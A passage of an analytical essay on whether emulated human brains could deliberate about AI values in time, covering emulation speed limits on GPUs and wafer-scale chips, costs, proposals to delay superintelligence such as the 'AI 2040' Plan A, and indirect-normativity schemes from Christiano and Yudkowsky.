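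djbinder thinks distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident about months or years. To learn how someone's beliefs change over 50 years of argument, the small network might need examples of 50-year arguments. At five times human speed, the full emulation would take ten calendar years to produce even one. By then the panel would have finished deliberating, and nobody would need the copy.

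This objection is weaker if a few subjective years of a person's responses to arguments are enough for a network to learn how that person responds in general. A project could also use the copy, which needs less computing power, to explore many lines of thought quickly, and then ask the full emulation to work through the most important ones. Neither approach would show whether the copy had missed a conclusion that the real person would have reached.

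### Why more speed is hard to get

An emulation that runs at N times human speed must complete N × 10,000 steps per second, which leaves 100/N microseconds for each step. In that time, every chip must update its neurons, send their spikes, and collect any spikes from other chips that affect the next step.

With 20,000 H100s, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons. Updating them at each simulation step takes about 1.5 billion operations, or 11 microseconds at the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. At five times human speed, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for everything else. At ten times human speed, a step can last only 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates take. djbinder therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed.

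Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic, and 40,000 H100s would update the neurons in under 6 microseconds. But it doesn't shorten the time a signal takes to travel between chips. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured 1.07 microseconds for one hop across the network of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. At a hundred times human speed, each simulation step would have to finish in one microsecond, less than the time for that one hop.

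Spikes also use network links inefficiently because they travel in small messages. The average message in Feng and colleagues' simulation was 357 bytes, while network links usually approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. *OACM* (2026), a paper on large simulations of spiking neurons, likewise attributes most of the lost time to processors waiting for one another and to large numbers of small packets.

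The 100/N rule is too strict in one respect, because the brain's signals are slow. If a spike takes several milliseconds to reach a distant region, the simulator has that much emulated time to deliver it. In Feng and colleagues' simulation the average delay was 75.7 steps, although the shortest was one. Their software sends the urgent spikes first and uses spare capacity to send others early. A good layout would also keep neurons with short connections on the same chip, so that mainly slow signals had to cross the network. These measures remove much of the waiting, but the neuron updates still take 11 microseconds. Even with a perfect network, 20,000 H100s would therefore run the emulation at less than nine times human speed.

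They would probably not reach a fivefold speed-up, because the 11 microseconds assumes that every chip works at its peak. Feng and colleagues sustained about 24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 1 per cent of their processors' combined peak of about 2,200 × 10¹⁵. Simulations of neurons with several compartments should use a larger share of peak speed, since they need more arithmetic for each piece of data the chip fetches. But a fivefold speed-up would require the neuron updates to run at more than half of peak speed to leave time for communication. Fivefold is therefore closer to an upper limit for today's GPUs, such as the H100, than to a best guess.

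Chips with more memory could make emulations slower, because each chip would hold more neurons. Seven thousand Blackwell Ultras could hold the pruned brain, but each would then have about 12 million neurons to update. If they did this kind of arithmetic no faster than an H100, each step would take about 33 microseconds and the emulation could not exceed three times human speed. It would be cheaper to run, but a project that wanted more speed would have to spread the brain over more chips and leave some of their memory unused.

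### The largest simulations so far

Only a few simulations have approached the size of a human brain. The best known is by a team at Fudan University, published in 2024 after an earlier draft. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times, and 119 seconds at 30. The speed djbinder quotes, 1/120 of real time, is the slowest of the three.

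The Fudan model would have to run between 325 and 600 times faster to reach five times human speed. A real emulation would be much more demanding, because the model uses simple neurons and sparse wiring and leaves out signal delays and learning. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, expect learning and realistic dendrites to require much more computation, perhaps so much that simulating neurons takes more than simulating synapses. They also want simulations to run much faster than real time, because many brain disorders develop over weeks or months.

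In an earlier technical paper, *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) traced the slowness to memory and communication, not arithmetic. They tested this by building an artificial brain in which each small region connected to only two neighbours. It ran much faster than a model of the same size with realistic wiring. Real brains are slow to simulate partly because their regions are connected over long distances, and an emulation of a particular person has to keep those connections.

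The Fudan model also took steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than in djbinder's estimate. Longer steps allow faster emulation because the chips have fewer of them to compute. Lu and colleagues checked the loss of accuracy by comparing their results with a run using steps of a thousandth of a millisecond. After one second, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5 per cent, and the errors tended to grow with time. That was acceptable for a comparison with brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds. The brain is noisy, so an emulated person might tolerate some error too, but nobody has tested such a model over hours, let alone decades.

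Feng and colleagues went further in 2026, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 computing nodes. They saved memory by regenerating synapses from a formula whenever the simulation needed them, instead of storing them all. This works because their model draws its detailed wiring at random from statistics measured in brain scans, and the same random-number formula can reproduce each draw. A real person's synapses depend on that person's experiences, so an emulation would have to store them.

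### Specialised chips

Researchers have simulated brain tissue much faster than real time, but only in tiny pieces. Their standard test is a model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) reviews the attempts to speed it up. When the model appeared in 2014, one second of activity took several minutes to simulate. In 2019 a computer built for simulating neurons ran it in real time, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran it 20 times faster than real time.

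Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record of 22.7 in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, using four commercial AI chips made by Graphcore. An ordinary processor spends most of a simulation like this waiting for data from separate memory chips. In a Graphcore chip, each core has its own small, fast memory beside it, so scattered data takes little longer to fetch than data stored together. The researchers also divided the synapses among the cores so that each core received spikes from only one group of neurons. Storing the synapses' strengths in 16 bits still gave accurate results, which supports one of djbinder's savings, although these synapses did not learn.

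Schöfmann and colleagues then doubled the number of chips from four to eight, and the speed-up fell to 15.6 at best. Updating the neurons was the smallest part of the work, so the extra chips saved little time on arithmetic and lost more on communication. The circuit had about a millionth of the brain's neurons, and four was the smallest number of chips whose memory could hold it. At the same density, a whole human brain would need about 2.3 million chips. The field's stated goal is a hundredfold speed-up, which nobody has yet reached even for this circuit.

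The Cerebras WSE-3 takes local memory further by making an entire silicon wafer into a single chip. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), it has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, which the cores can read at 21 petabytes a second. That is about 7,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. But 44 gigabytes is only a little over half of an H100's memory. Storing 2 petabytes of pruned synapses would take about 45,000 wafers, and the unpruned brain about 80,000.

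On a machine of that size, arithmetic would no longer limit the speed of emulation. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) reports 48 kilobytes of memory per core. An unpruned neuron and its synapses take about 41 kilobytes, so each core would hold roughly one neuron. Updating that neuron takes 345 operations, which a core could do in well under a microsecond.

Communication would still limit the speed. Each core can send messages only to its four neighbours, so on a roughly square grid a signal may have to pass through about 1,900 cores to cross the wafer. If each hop takes a billionth of a second, the longest journey takes about two microseconds. That would allow about 50 times human speed if every spike had to arrive within one simulation step, and more if the software used the brain's own signalling delays.

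Connections between wafers are much slower, because each of the machine's external links runs at 100 gigabits a second. If every neuron fires once a second and each spike has to reach 100 other wafers as an 8-byte message, one link would be full at about 17 times human speed. If each spike had to reach only ten other wafers, the link would be full at about 170 times human speed, so a layout that followed the brain's geography could raise the limit considerably.

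These calculations suggest that specialised hardware could raise the limit from about five to several tens, and perhaps to a hundred or more. But nobody has run a brain-sized model on wafers, and devoting tens of thousands of wafers to one person would be an extraordinary commitment.

### The case for a thousandfold speed-up

Much higher speeds are common in the literature on emulation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes an emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a human brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated workers who typically run at about a thousand times human speed.

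Such figures have a sound physical basis. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at no more than about 120 metres a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second and signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A machine with a separate circuit for each neuron could in principle exploit most of that difference, but a GPU can't because it has to work through millions of neurons at every step.

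At a thousand times human speed, a simulation step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres, so a machine that had to synchronise all its parts at every step would have to fit inside one room. The brain's own delays relax this limit, because a spike that takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain would have 10 microseconds to cross the machine, enough for light to travel two kilometres through fibre. Physics therefore doesn't rule out a thousandfold speed-up, but it would take hardware that nobody has designed.

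Hanson and Bostrom described what emulation might become once the technology matured. The deliberators considered here would have to work within months or years of the first emulation, probably on hardware that factories were already making for AI. Advanced AI could design better chips much faster than people do, but a factory still needs months to turn a finished design into working chips. So for the first few years, s is more likely to be below ten than above a hundred.

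### Surplus hardware

The speed and number of the first emulations depend on which required technology arrives last. If sufficient computing power arrives last, the first project will barely be able to afford one emulation. If the neuroscience arrives last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, and a breakthrough could lead to many emulations, or very fast ones, almost at once.

Sandberg measured surplus hardware in his simulation as the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day emulation became possible. In the runs where hardware came last, that number was between a thousandth and one. In the runs where scanning or neuroscience came last, it was typically fewer than a thousand, but a quarter of the results reached several billion. Sandberg doubted the most extreme cases, which occurred when the brain turned out to be simple and the breakthrough came after decades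 of progress in computing. He also noted that surplus hardware could produce fast emulations only to the extent that a brain's work can be divided among processors.

Neuroscience seems likely to be the last requirement to be met, but the surplus of computing power would be modest if emulation arrived in the next few years. At $40,000 an hour, $1 million would run one emulated person for 25 hours. The world's 40 million H100-equivalents could run about 2,000 people at once, and 1 per cent of them could run 20. The forecast behind that figure is for 100 million by the end of 2027, enough for 5,000 people or, at 1 per cent, 50.

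A longer wait would increase the number of emulations more than their speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that hardware's peak arithmetic speed has risen about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. If those trends lasted another 20 years, chips would do arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, but the links between them would carry only about 29 times as much data. If speed-ups rose in proportion to link bandwidth, five times human speed would become about 145 times. Even that is optimistic, because signal delay usually improves more slowly than bandwidth.

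### Ten people for fifty years

Suppose a project wants ten emulated people to deliberate for 50 subjective years, at five times human speed and $40,000 an hour each. The deliberation takes 50/5 = 10 calendar years. Ten people cost $400,000 an hour, so ten years of about 8,766 hours each cost about $35 billion. The panel would use 200,000 H100s throughout, or about 0.5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2026. A government could afford this, and so could a large company, given what companies now invest in AI, so the ten years are a bigger obstacle than the money.

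Only the speed-up varies in the next table. The last two rows assume that the work divides perfectly among as many chips as the neuron updates require, with no time lost to communication. Schöfmann and colleagues' experience with eight chips suggests that this assumption is far too optimistic about GPUs.

| Speed-up | H100s per person | Calendar time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 50 years | $175 billion |
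| 5 | 20,000 | 10 years | $35 billion |
| 100 | At least 230,000 | 6 months | At least $20 billion |
| 1,000 | At least 2.3 million | 18 days | At least $20 billion |

Running the panel faster need not cost more per subjective year. At low speeds, the project pays for chips to hold a person in memory while most of the chips' arithmetic circuits sit idle, so each subjective year costs more. Above about nine times human speed, the neuron updates determine the cost, and a subjective year takes the same amount of arithmetic at any speed. But running ten people at a thousand times human speed would take 23 million H100s at once, more than half the world's stock.

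Running more copies can't replace speed, because copies save time only on work they can divide. Suppose 30 of the 50 years consist of steps that depend on one another, as when someone has to absorb an objection before finding a reply, and the other 20 consist of separate questions. Ten copies of the panel could split those questions and finish them in two subjective years. The whole deliberation would then take 32 subjective years, or 6.4 calendar years instead of 10, and no number of copies could bring it below six calendar years.

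Each copy would also need as much computing power as an emulation of another person, because it would soon have its own memories and require separate synapses. If ten copies pursued ten lines of argument for two years, each would then have to read and understand the other nine's findings before it could use them, which would add to the sequential work. In the 28 months before the constitution became permanent, a panel running at five times human speed would get through about 12 of its 30 years of sequential work, however many copies the project ran.

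## Changing the order of arrival

On current forecasts, emulation arrives after transformative AI, leaving emulated people little time to deliberate. People who want emulated deliberation to count could try to speed up emulation or delay AI. Advocates of emulation have mostly concentrated on speeding it up, because that needs no agreement between governments.

### The case for hurrying

In May 2023, Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for a workshop that Anders Sandberg co-chaired. Many people had recently begun to expect AGI sooner, and the organisers wanted to know whether a determined effort could bring forward brain emulation too. They hoped that speeding up emulation, which they considered safer, would reduce the danger from AGI. This could work only if there was enough time before AGI, extra effort could speed up emulation substantially, and the rush did not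 create serious new risks.

In a talk, Sandberg asked whether AI and emulation were a "match made in heaven", a race between a tortoise and a hare, or a case of too little, too late. He saw gradual but significant progress since his 2008 roadmap and thought some parts of the work were ready to be sped up, though he remained cautious about the rest.

David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for a world in which advanced AI is ten years away. He proposed expanding brain tissue, labelling its proteins with fluorescent antibodies and imaging many slices in parallel. Meanwhile, researchers would experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. An AI could then fill in the parameters of neurons that researchers had only scanned. Schons now recommends a similar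 approach.

Other speakers were more optimistic. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought that scanning every synapse could take one year and cost less than $100 million. djbinder later estimated that the scan would cost about $4 billion. Logan Collins suggested that one X-ray beam at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could image an expanded human brain in about a year. His voxels would be 300 nanometres wide in tissue stretched fourfold, or 75 nanometres in the original brain. Imaging synapses requires voxels about 15 nanometres wide, and there would be 125 times as many of them. At the same speed per voxel, the scan would take about 125 years.

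The workshop gave its three winning proposals $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. One of the unfunded proposals would have cost about $10 million. Its team would record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, train a neural network to behave like the mouse, and then compare the network with a scan of the mouse's brain. The network could have the same weakness as a language model trained on a diary, because many different brains could produce the same recorded behaviour. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* describes a follow-up meeting in 2024 that drew 60 experts, but interest has grown much faster than funding.

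Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, gives a different reason to start early. Koene, who works at Carboncopies, borrows the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI companies are increasing their spending on computing power too quickly to continue past about the early 2030s. If they haven't reached AGI by then, progress will slow sharply, and the missing ideas may have to come from the human brain. Emulation research would therefore be a hedge in case scaling fails.

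The hedge also makes sense for emulated deliberation, because a long delay in AI is what would give emulation a real chance of coming first. But Koene wrote that it would be clear within a few years whether scaling had succeeded, and the evidence since then points towards success. And if insights from emulation research would help AI recover after scaling failed, as Koene argues, they would also shorten the delay that made the hedge worthwhile.

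### What early money would buy

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder estimates that an extra $100 million spent before AGI would bring human emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. djbinder gets this figure by multiplying the time that all early research would save by the new money's share of the total.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Time the whole field saves | Share of the extra $100 million | Time the extra money saves |
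|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

A longer wait for AGI gives the field more time to produce something useful, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of the total, so the last column stays low. djbinder expects even $1 billion to save only about half a month.

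These numbers are low because djbinder assumes that later AI would redo most of the work. The longest delay after AGI would be working out how synapses change, which djbinder thinks requires AI close to human level. Researchers could scan mice and build microscopes in the meantime, so finishing those jobs early would save little time.

The assumption is reasonable for work that consists of thinking, such as designing experiments or writing software, but weaker for work that consists of waiting. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, however clever the experimenter. By djbinder's figures, $100 million would pay for about a million measurements on them. If those measurements spared the later project one two-month batch, they would save nearly seven times as much time as djbinder estimates. The estimate, an average saving of 0.3 months, therefore implies only about a 15 per cent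 chance of sparing a batch. That might be right, since today's researchers don't know which experiments an advanced AI would choose. They could improve the odds by storing the preserved cells, which a later project might be able to stain again for other proteins.

The bottom row of the table looks too pessimistic. Schons thinks that about $1 billion could produce a convincing mouse emulation, so $3 billion over 20 years might pay for one. djbinder's schedule allows 5 to 16 months for learning the rules of plasticity and emulating a mouse. Schons's emulation might not learn over long periods, so some of that work would remain, but a saving of only three months would be surprising.

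djbinder's estimate also covers only the time needed to build an emulation, and early money might do more to shorten C, the time needed to check it. Volunteers who expect to be scanned could spend the preceding decade sitting for interviews, memory tests and brain recordings. Testers could then compare how an emulated person's opinions changed over ten subjective years with how the living person's had changed over ten real ones. No later AI could produce that record in a few months. Following 100 volunteers at $50,000 a year each would cost $50 million over the decade, and the data would keep their value even if AI redid all the neuroscience.

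### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

The strategy must also meet the workshop's condition that hurrying not create serious new risks. Participants worried that understanding human cognition well enough to copy it might speed up AI. An online essay argues this point in detail, and its author calls emulation research net harmful by default.

Its author expects partial results, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron learns over several hours, to come long before a complete emulation. AI companies would be best placed to use such a discovery, and they wouldn't need to emulate the rest of the brain. A finished emulation would be very valuable for safety, but solving 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would mostly help AI. Since a project is much more likely to stop somewhere in that range than to finish, funding one does harm on average.

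Secrecy seems unlikely to prevent this. The author doubts that a project large enough to emulate a brain could keep its discoveries private for years. Copying the brain without understanding it would avoid the problem in principle, but nobody knows how to do that. Engineers could use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge, but the resulting mind would be only partly human and would lose the main safety advantage of emulation.

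This objection applies especially to emulated deliberation. A project could avoid studying how neurons learn over long periods, which the author considers the most dangerous knowledge, but its emulations would then be useless for a long reflection. The author is less worried about mapping the brain's wiring, which reveals less about how the brain learns and is already among the best-funded parts of the work.

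Daniel Eth's 2017 paper, *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes*, compared the safety of three routes to AGI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a particular person. Eth followed Nick Bostrom in ranking the loosely brain-based route as the least safe, because such a system would be messy and hard to control, and would not inherit human compassion. He preferred emulation to come first, partly because fast emulated people might then build more powerful kinds of AI more carefully. He proposed favouring tools that emulation needs more than the other routes do, such as tiny probes that record inside a living brain. Funders could apply the same principle even without such probes.

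djbinder replies to the objection with another estimate, that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day. Of 20 major innovations in deep learning, djbinder finds a strong debt to neuroscience in only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989. Allowing for weaker influences, djbinder credits neuroscience with about 3 per cent of future AI progress. An investment of $100 million is about 7 per cent of what the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days.

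This estimate treats emulation research as average neuroscience, which the essay's author disputes. Suppose AI lacks one fundamental idea, finding it would speed up AI by five years, and a $100 million emulation project has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The expected acceleration is then 18 days. With a chance of one in 2,000, it is about a day. Nobody can measure that probability, but recent history supports the lower figure, since AI companies have come close to automating their own research with almost no help from neuroscience. If a superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, there is very little time for an idea borrowed from the brain to speed up AI.

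If emulation has to wait for advanced AI anyway, the deliberators lose nothing when AI arrives earlier, but everyone else has less time to make AI safe. If neuroscientists are trying to finish emulation before advanced AI arrives, each day by which they speed up AI leaves one day less for deliberation.

### A plan to delay superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for slowing AI is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its main storyline, Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

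Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to detect cheating. They take joint control of the factories that make AI chips and use sales records to trace the chips that already exist. They then move these chips into data centres that both sides can inspect with monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to develop. The scenario's creators estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

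The two governments also set a limit on AI capability and raise it together from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. These systems work inside guarded data centres, mostly on how to make stronger AI safe, while people debate what values stronger AI should have. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the systems share human aims, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Human leaders, elected or not, still decide ordinary policy.

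Alexander gives three main reasons for not waiting much longer. Treaties break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after about two years. A secret project running on the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might reach superintelligence after a little more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI would eventually need so little computing power that inspectors could not find it.

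Readers raised emulation in the public discussion of the scenario. One asked what E11 Bio and Eon Systems would be doing during ten years in which AI could automate much of science. Another suggested uploading wise people and running them at high speed instead of designing a superintelligence from scratch. A member of the AI Futures Project agreed that, among other technologies, the scenario was no doubt "missing some important stuff". When asked about enhancing human intelligence more generally, one of the scenario's creators said it seemed less important than others believed and could even make people race to superintelligence faster.

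Plan A could also worsen the risk that emulation research speeds up AI. It requires companies to publish their algorithms, partly so that nobody gains much by investing in better ones. If the same rule covered emulation, a project that discovered how the brain learns would have to tell everyone, including anyone running a secret project. The controls on chips would limit the damage but not eliminate it.

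### Whether ten years would be enough

Plan A would give emulation researchers several years in which AI is as good as the best human scientists but there is no superintelligence. The table assumes that such AI arrives at the start of 2035 and that neuroscience then goes ten times faster, as Amodei predicts for biology. It also allows one year for checks and has a panel run at five times human speed until the start of 2040.

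| Forecast without AI | Emulation first runs | Checks finish | Subjective years before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, about 2048 | Spring 2036 | Spring 2037 | About 13 |
| Sandberg's median, 2064 | Late 2037 | Late 2038 | About 5 |
| Neuroscientists' median, 2125 | 2044 | 2045 | None |

Ten years would therefore probably be enough to build an emulation if Schons or Sandberg is roughly right, but not enough for anything like a long reflection.

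The estimate could be too low, because AI would already be helping in the early 2030s. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in Plan A roughly doubles every year, which would make it much easier to build tens of thousands of microscopes. A pause would also give engineers time to design chips for emulation. Wafer-sized chips might allow emulations to run at 50 times human speed, and the panel in the top row would then live through about 135 years.

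The handover in 2040 would not have to settle everything. Alexander says that if the trusted AI systems asked to have until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should agree. But in the scenario's epilogue, space is divided up. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this division would turn the distribution of wealth before AGI into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. A panel that hoped to influence the terms would have to finish before the division.

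Stopping AI altogether would allow more time for emulation research but give it less help from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes waiting until superintelligence can be developed safely, without fixing a date. It acknowledges that this would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. *AI 2040* includes a similar option called Plan S, which one commenter described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. A 25-year shutdown beginning in 2030 would end after Schons's optimistic date for human emulation but before Sandberg's median.

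Some readers of *AI 2040* want governments to destroy chip factories as well, so that undoing the agreement would take 10 to 20 years. This would hinder emulated deliberation, since one emulated person needs about 20,000 of today's chips. Neuroscientists might finish a model of a human brain but lack the chips to run it.

None of these agreements is close. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) notes, but that is far short of shared control of chip factories. The schedule has also tightened. The AI Futures Project's Plan A took superintelligence in 2030 as its starting point, but by November the project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, governments would need working inspections in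 about the time it takes to develop the inspection equipment.

### Hurrying during a fragile pause

djbinder thinks early spending on emulation would matter mainly if governments agreed to halt further AI development and the halt was in danger of collapsing. If it lasted indefinitely, emulation would arrive eventually without the extra money. If it collapsed at once, emulation would come too late either way.

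Suppose that the halt has the same chance h of collapsing in each short interval, measured per month. The probability that it lasts at least t months is then e^(−ht). Emulation takes T months to build, and early investment saves d of them. The investment changes the outcome only if the halt collapses after month T − d but before month T, which has a probability of

**V = e^(−h(T−d)) − e^(−hT)**

When d is small, this is approximately h·d·e^(−hT). Raising h makes a collapse in the critical interval more likely if the halt lasts until then, but it also makes the halt less likely to last that long. The probability is highest at h = 1/T, when the halt lasts as long on average as the emulation takes to build, and its maximum is d/(eT), or about 0.37d/T.

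With djbinder's figures, d is 0.3 months and T is 12, so V is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent. djbinder considers 0.3 per cent more realistic, because the halt is unlikely to be exactly the most favourable length. The estimate also gives only a 1 per cent chance that emulations would be useful and the world would agree to a halt, and supposes that having them in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying 0.3 per cent, 1 per cent and ten percentage points gives a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

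If early work saved six months instead, d would no longer be small compared with T, and the approximation would understate the benefit. The exact formula becomes V = x − x², where x = e^(−6h) is the probability that the halt lasts six months. V is largest when x is one half, where it reaches 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under the approximation.

The difference between 0.9 and 25 per cent comes entirely from the number of months saved, so djbinder's low valuation depends heavily on the assumption that AI would redo the early work. Sparing the project one two-month batch of neurons would be worth up to 6.7 per cent. Saving six months would be much harder, because it would require doing half of a one-year project in advance and probably already having a working mouse emulation.

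| Average length of the halt | Saving 0.3 months | Saving 2 months | Saving 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7% | 5.4% | 23% |
| 12 months | 0.9% | 6.7% | 24% |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 1.5% | 4.6% |

These figures all concern the first emulation, but the halt would also have to last while testers checked the deliberators and while the deliberators thought. If building takes 12 months, checks take another 12, and ten subjective years of thinking at five times human speed take 24, the halt has to last 48 months. Saving six of those months is worth at most about 5 per cent, and saving 0.3 months at most 0.2 per cent.

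The formula's constant risk of collapse is a simplification. Under Plan A the risk would probably grow as secret projects advanced and chips became cheaper. Even so, the formula gives a sense of whether shortening the work or prolonging the halt matters more. A halt with an average length of ten years would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting all 48 months. Cutting six months from the work would raise that to 70 per cent, while doubling the halt's average length would raise it to 82 per cent.

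## What emulated deliberation could still decide if it comes late

Emulated people would probably arrive after superintelligence, if they arrive at all, so their influence depends on which decisions are still open by then. A delay of about a year fits the faster end of djbinder's schedule. A ten-year delay fits the neuroscientists' median date if research goes ten times faster, and a fifty-year delay is plausible if AI helps little or nobody pays for the work. The table assumes that no agreement requires anyone to wait.

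| Delay after superintelligence | Decisions that may have closed | Decisions that may still be open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | What the first superintelligent systems aim at, and who controls them | Most treaties and constitutions, and nearly all of space |
| 10 years | The terms between the great powers and the ownership of the solar system. If industry doubles every two months, the ownership of distant stars too | How people use distant stars, if the craft sent there wait for instructions |
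| 50 years | The ownership of distant stars, even if industry doubles only once a year | The use of those stars, and whatever independent powers have kept temporary |

If emulation came even a year late, emulated people probably couldn't advise on what the first superintelligence should aim at, and many later decisions may follow from that choice. People could limit the loss by describing the deliberation to the AI in advance, postponing irreversible decisions, or asking emulated people to review the results.

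### Values by reference

Someone writing a will can leave money to "whichever charity my sister thinks best" without knowing which one she will pick. People could similarly give an AI its values by telling it to pursue whatever an idealised deliberation would conclude. Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. In the encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity*, Pablo defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

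The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out an unusually exact version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He wrote that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The construction has five steps.

1. Researchers record a volunteer's brain and behaviour, and define H as the simplest mathematical model that fits the recordings. They don't have to find this model. The phrase "the smallest prime number with a trillion digits" also picks out one number, although nobody has written it down.
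2. They define T, an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. The rules of an ordinary programming language are enough for this, as long as they set no limit on memory.
3. They consider what H would do if connected to T. The volunteer could create pleasant surroundings, copies of themselves, emulations of other people and simulations of whole worlds like Earth, and this community could think for as long as it liked.
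4. At the end, the volunteer outputs a number, U. The volunteer can make U depend on what the real AI does, for example by simulating the AI and marking its conduct.
5. The AI's only goal is to make U as high as possible.

No computer could carry out the third step, but the AI only has to reason about its result. You can be confident that an engineer you have never met would reject a design for a bridge that would collapse. An AI could similarly infer that the deliberators would give it a low mark for torturing people, long before it could guess their views on population ethics.

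This doesn't require anyone to build an emulation, so the timing depends on whether the AI can predict the deliberators well enough by the time it does anything irreversible, not on when an emulation could be built and checked. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his short summary of the idea, Christiano wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal makes it possible to raise precise objections.

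### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, had proposed something broader but less exact in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B. A superintelligence would extrapolate everyone's volition by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had matured together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. It might start from a complete readout of each person's brain or from a rougher model of their mind.

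Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

As emulated deliberators grow more distant from people alive today, their positive instructions should lose force faster than their warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's remote descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody now could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

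Christiano specifies the whole procedure but starts it with one volunteer, so the outcome depends heavily on who that is. Yudkowsky includes everyone alive but describes the central calculation only as "something complicated". He expects the first version to be imperfect, and its main task would be to work out what better procedure people would want instead. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds that the arguments people hear during the extrapolation must not be "hacking" their brains. Someone would have to define the difference between persuasion and hacking, for emulated panels as well as imaginary ones.

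In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses an alternative: telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it use its superior intelligence to find out what that is. If it can't find moral truths of the necessary kind, it falls back on Yudkowsky's procedure or shuts down. If it can, human deliberators, emulated or not, have nothing left to do, and people would have to accept conclusions they might have no way to check.

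### Predicting minds that nobody has checked

The AI would have to predict the thoughts of people in a situation no human has ever been in. One commenter on Christiano's summary showed that an exact definition might not help. Suppose the researchers gave the AI a cryptographic hash of the volunteer's brain recordings, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the data. The code would still identify the right person, because an unlimited search could find the recordings that match it. But the AI could learn nothing from the code about what that person values.

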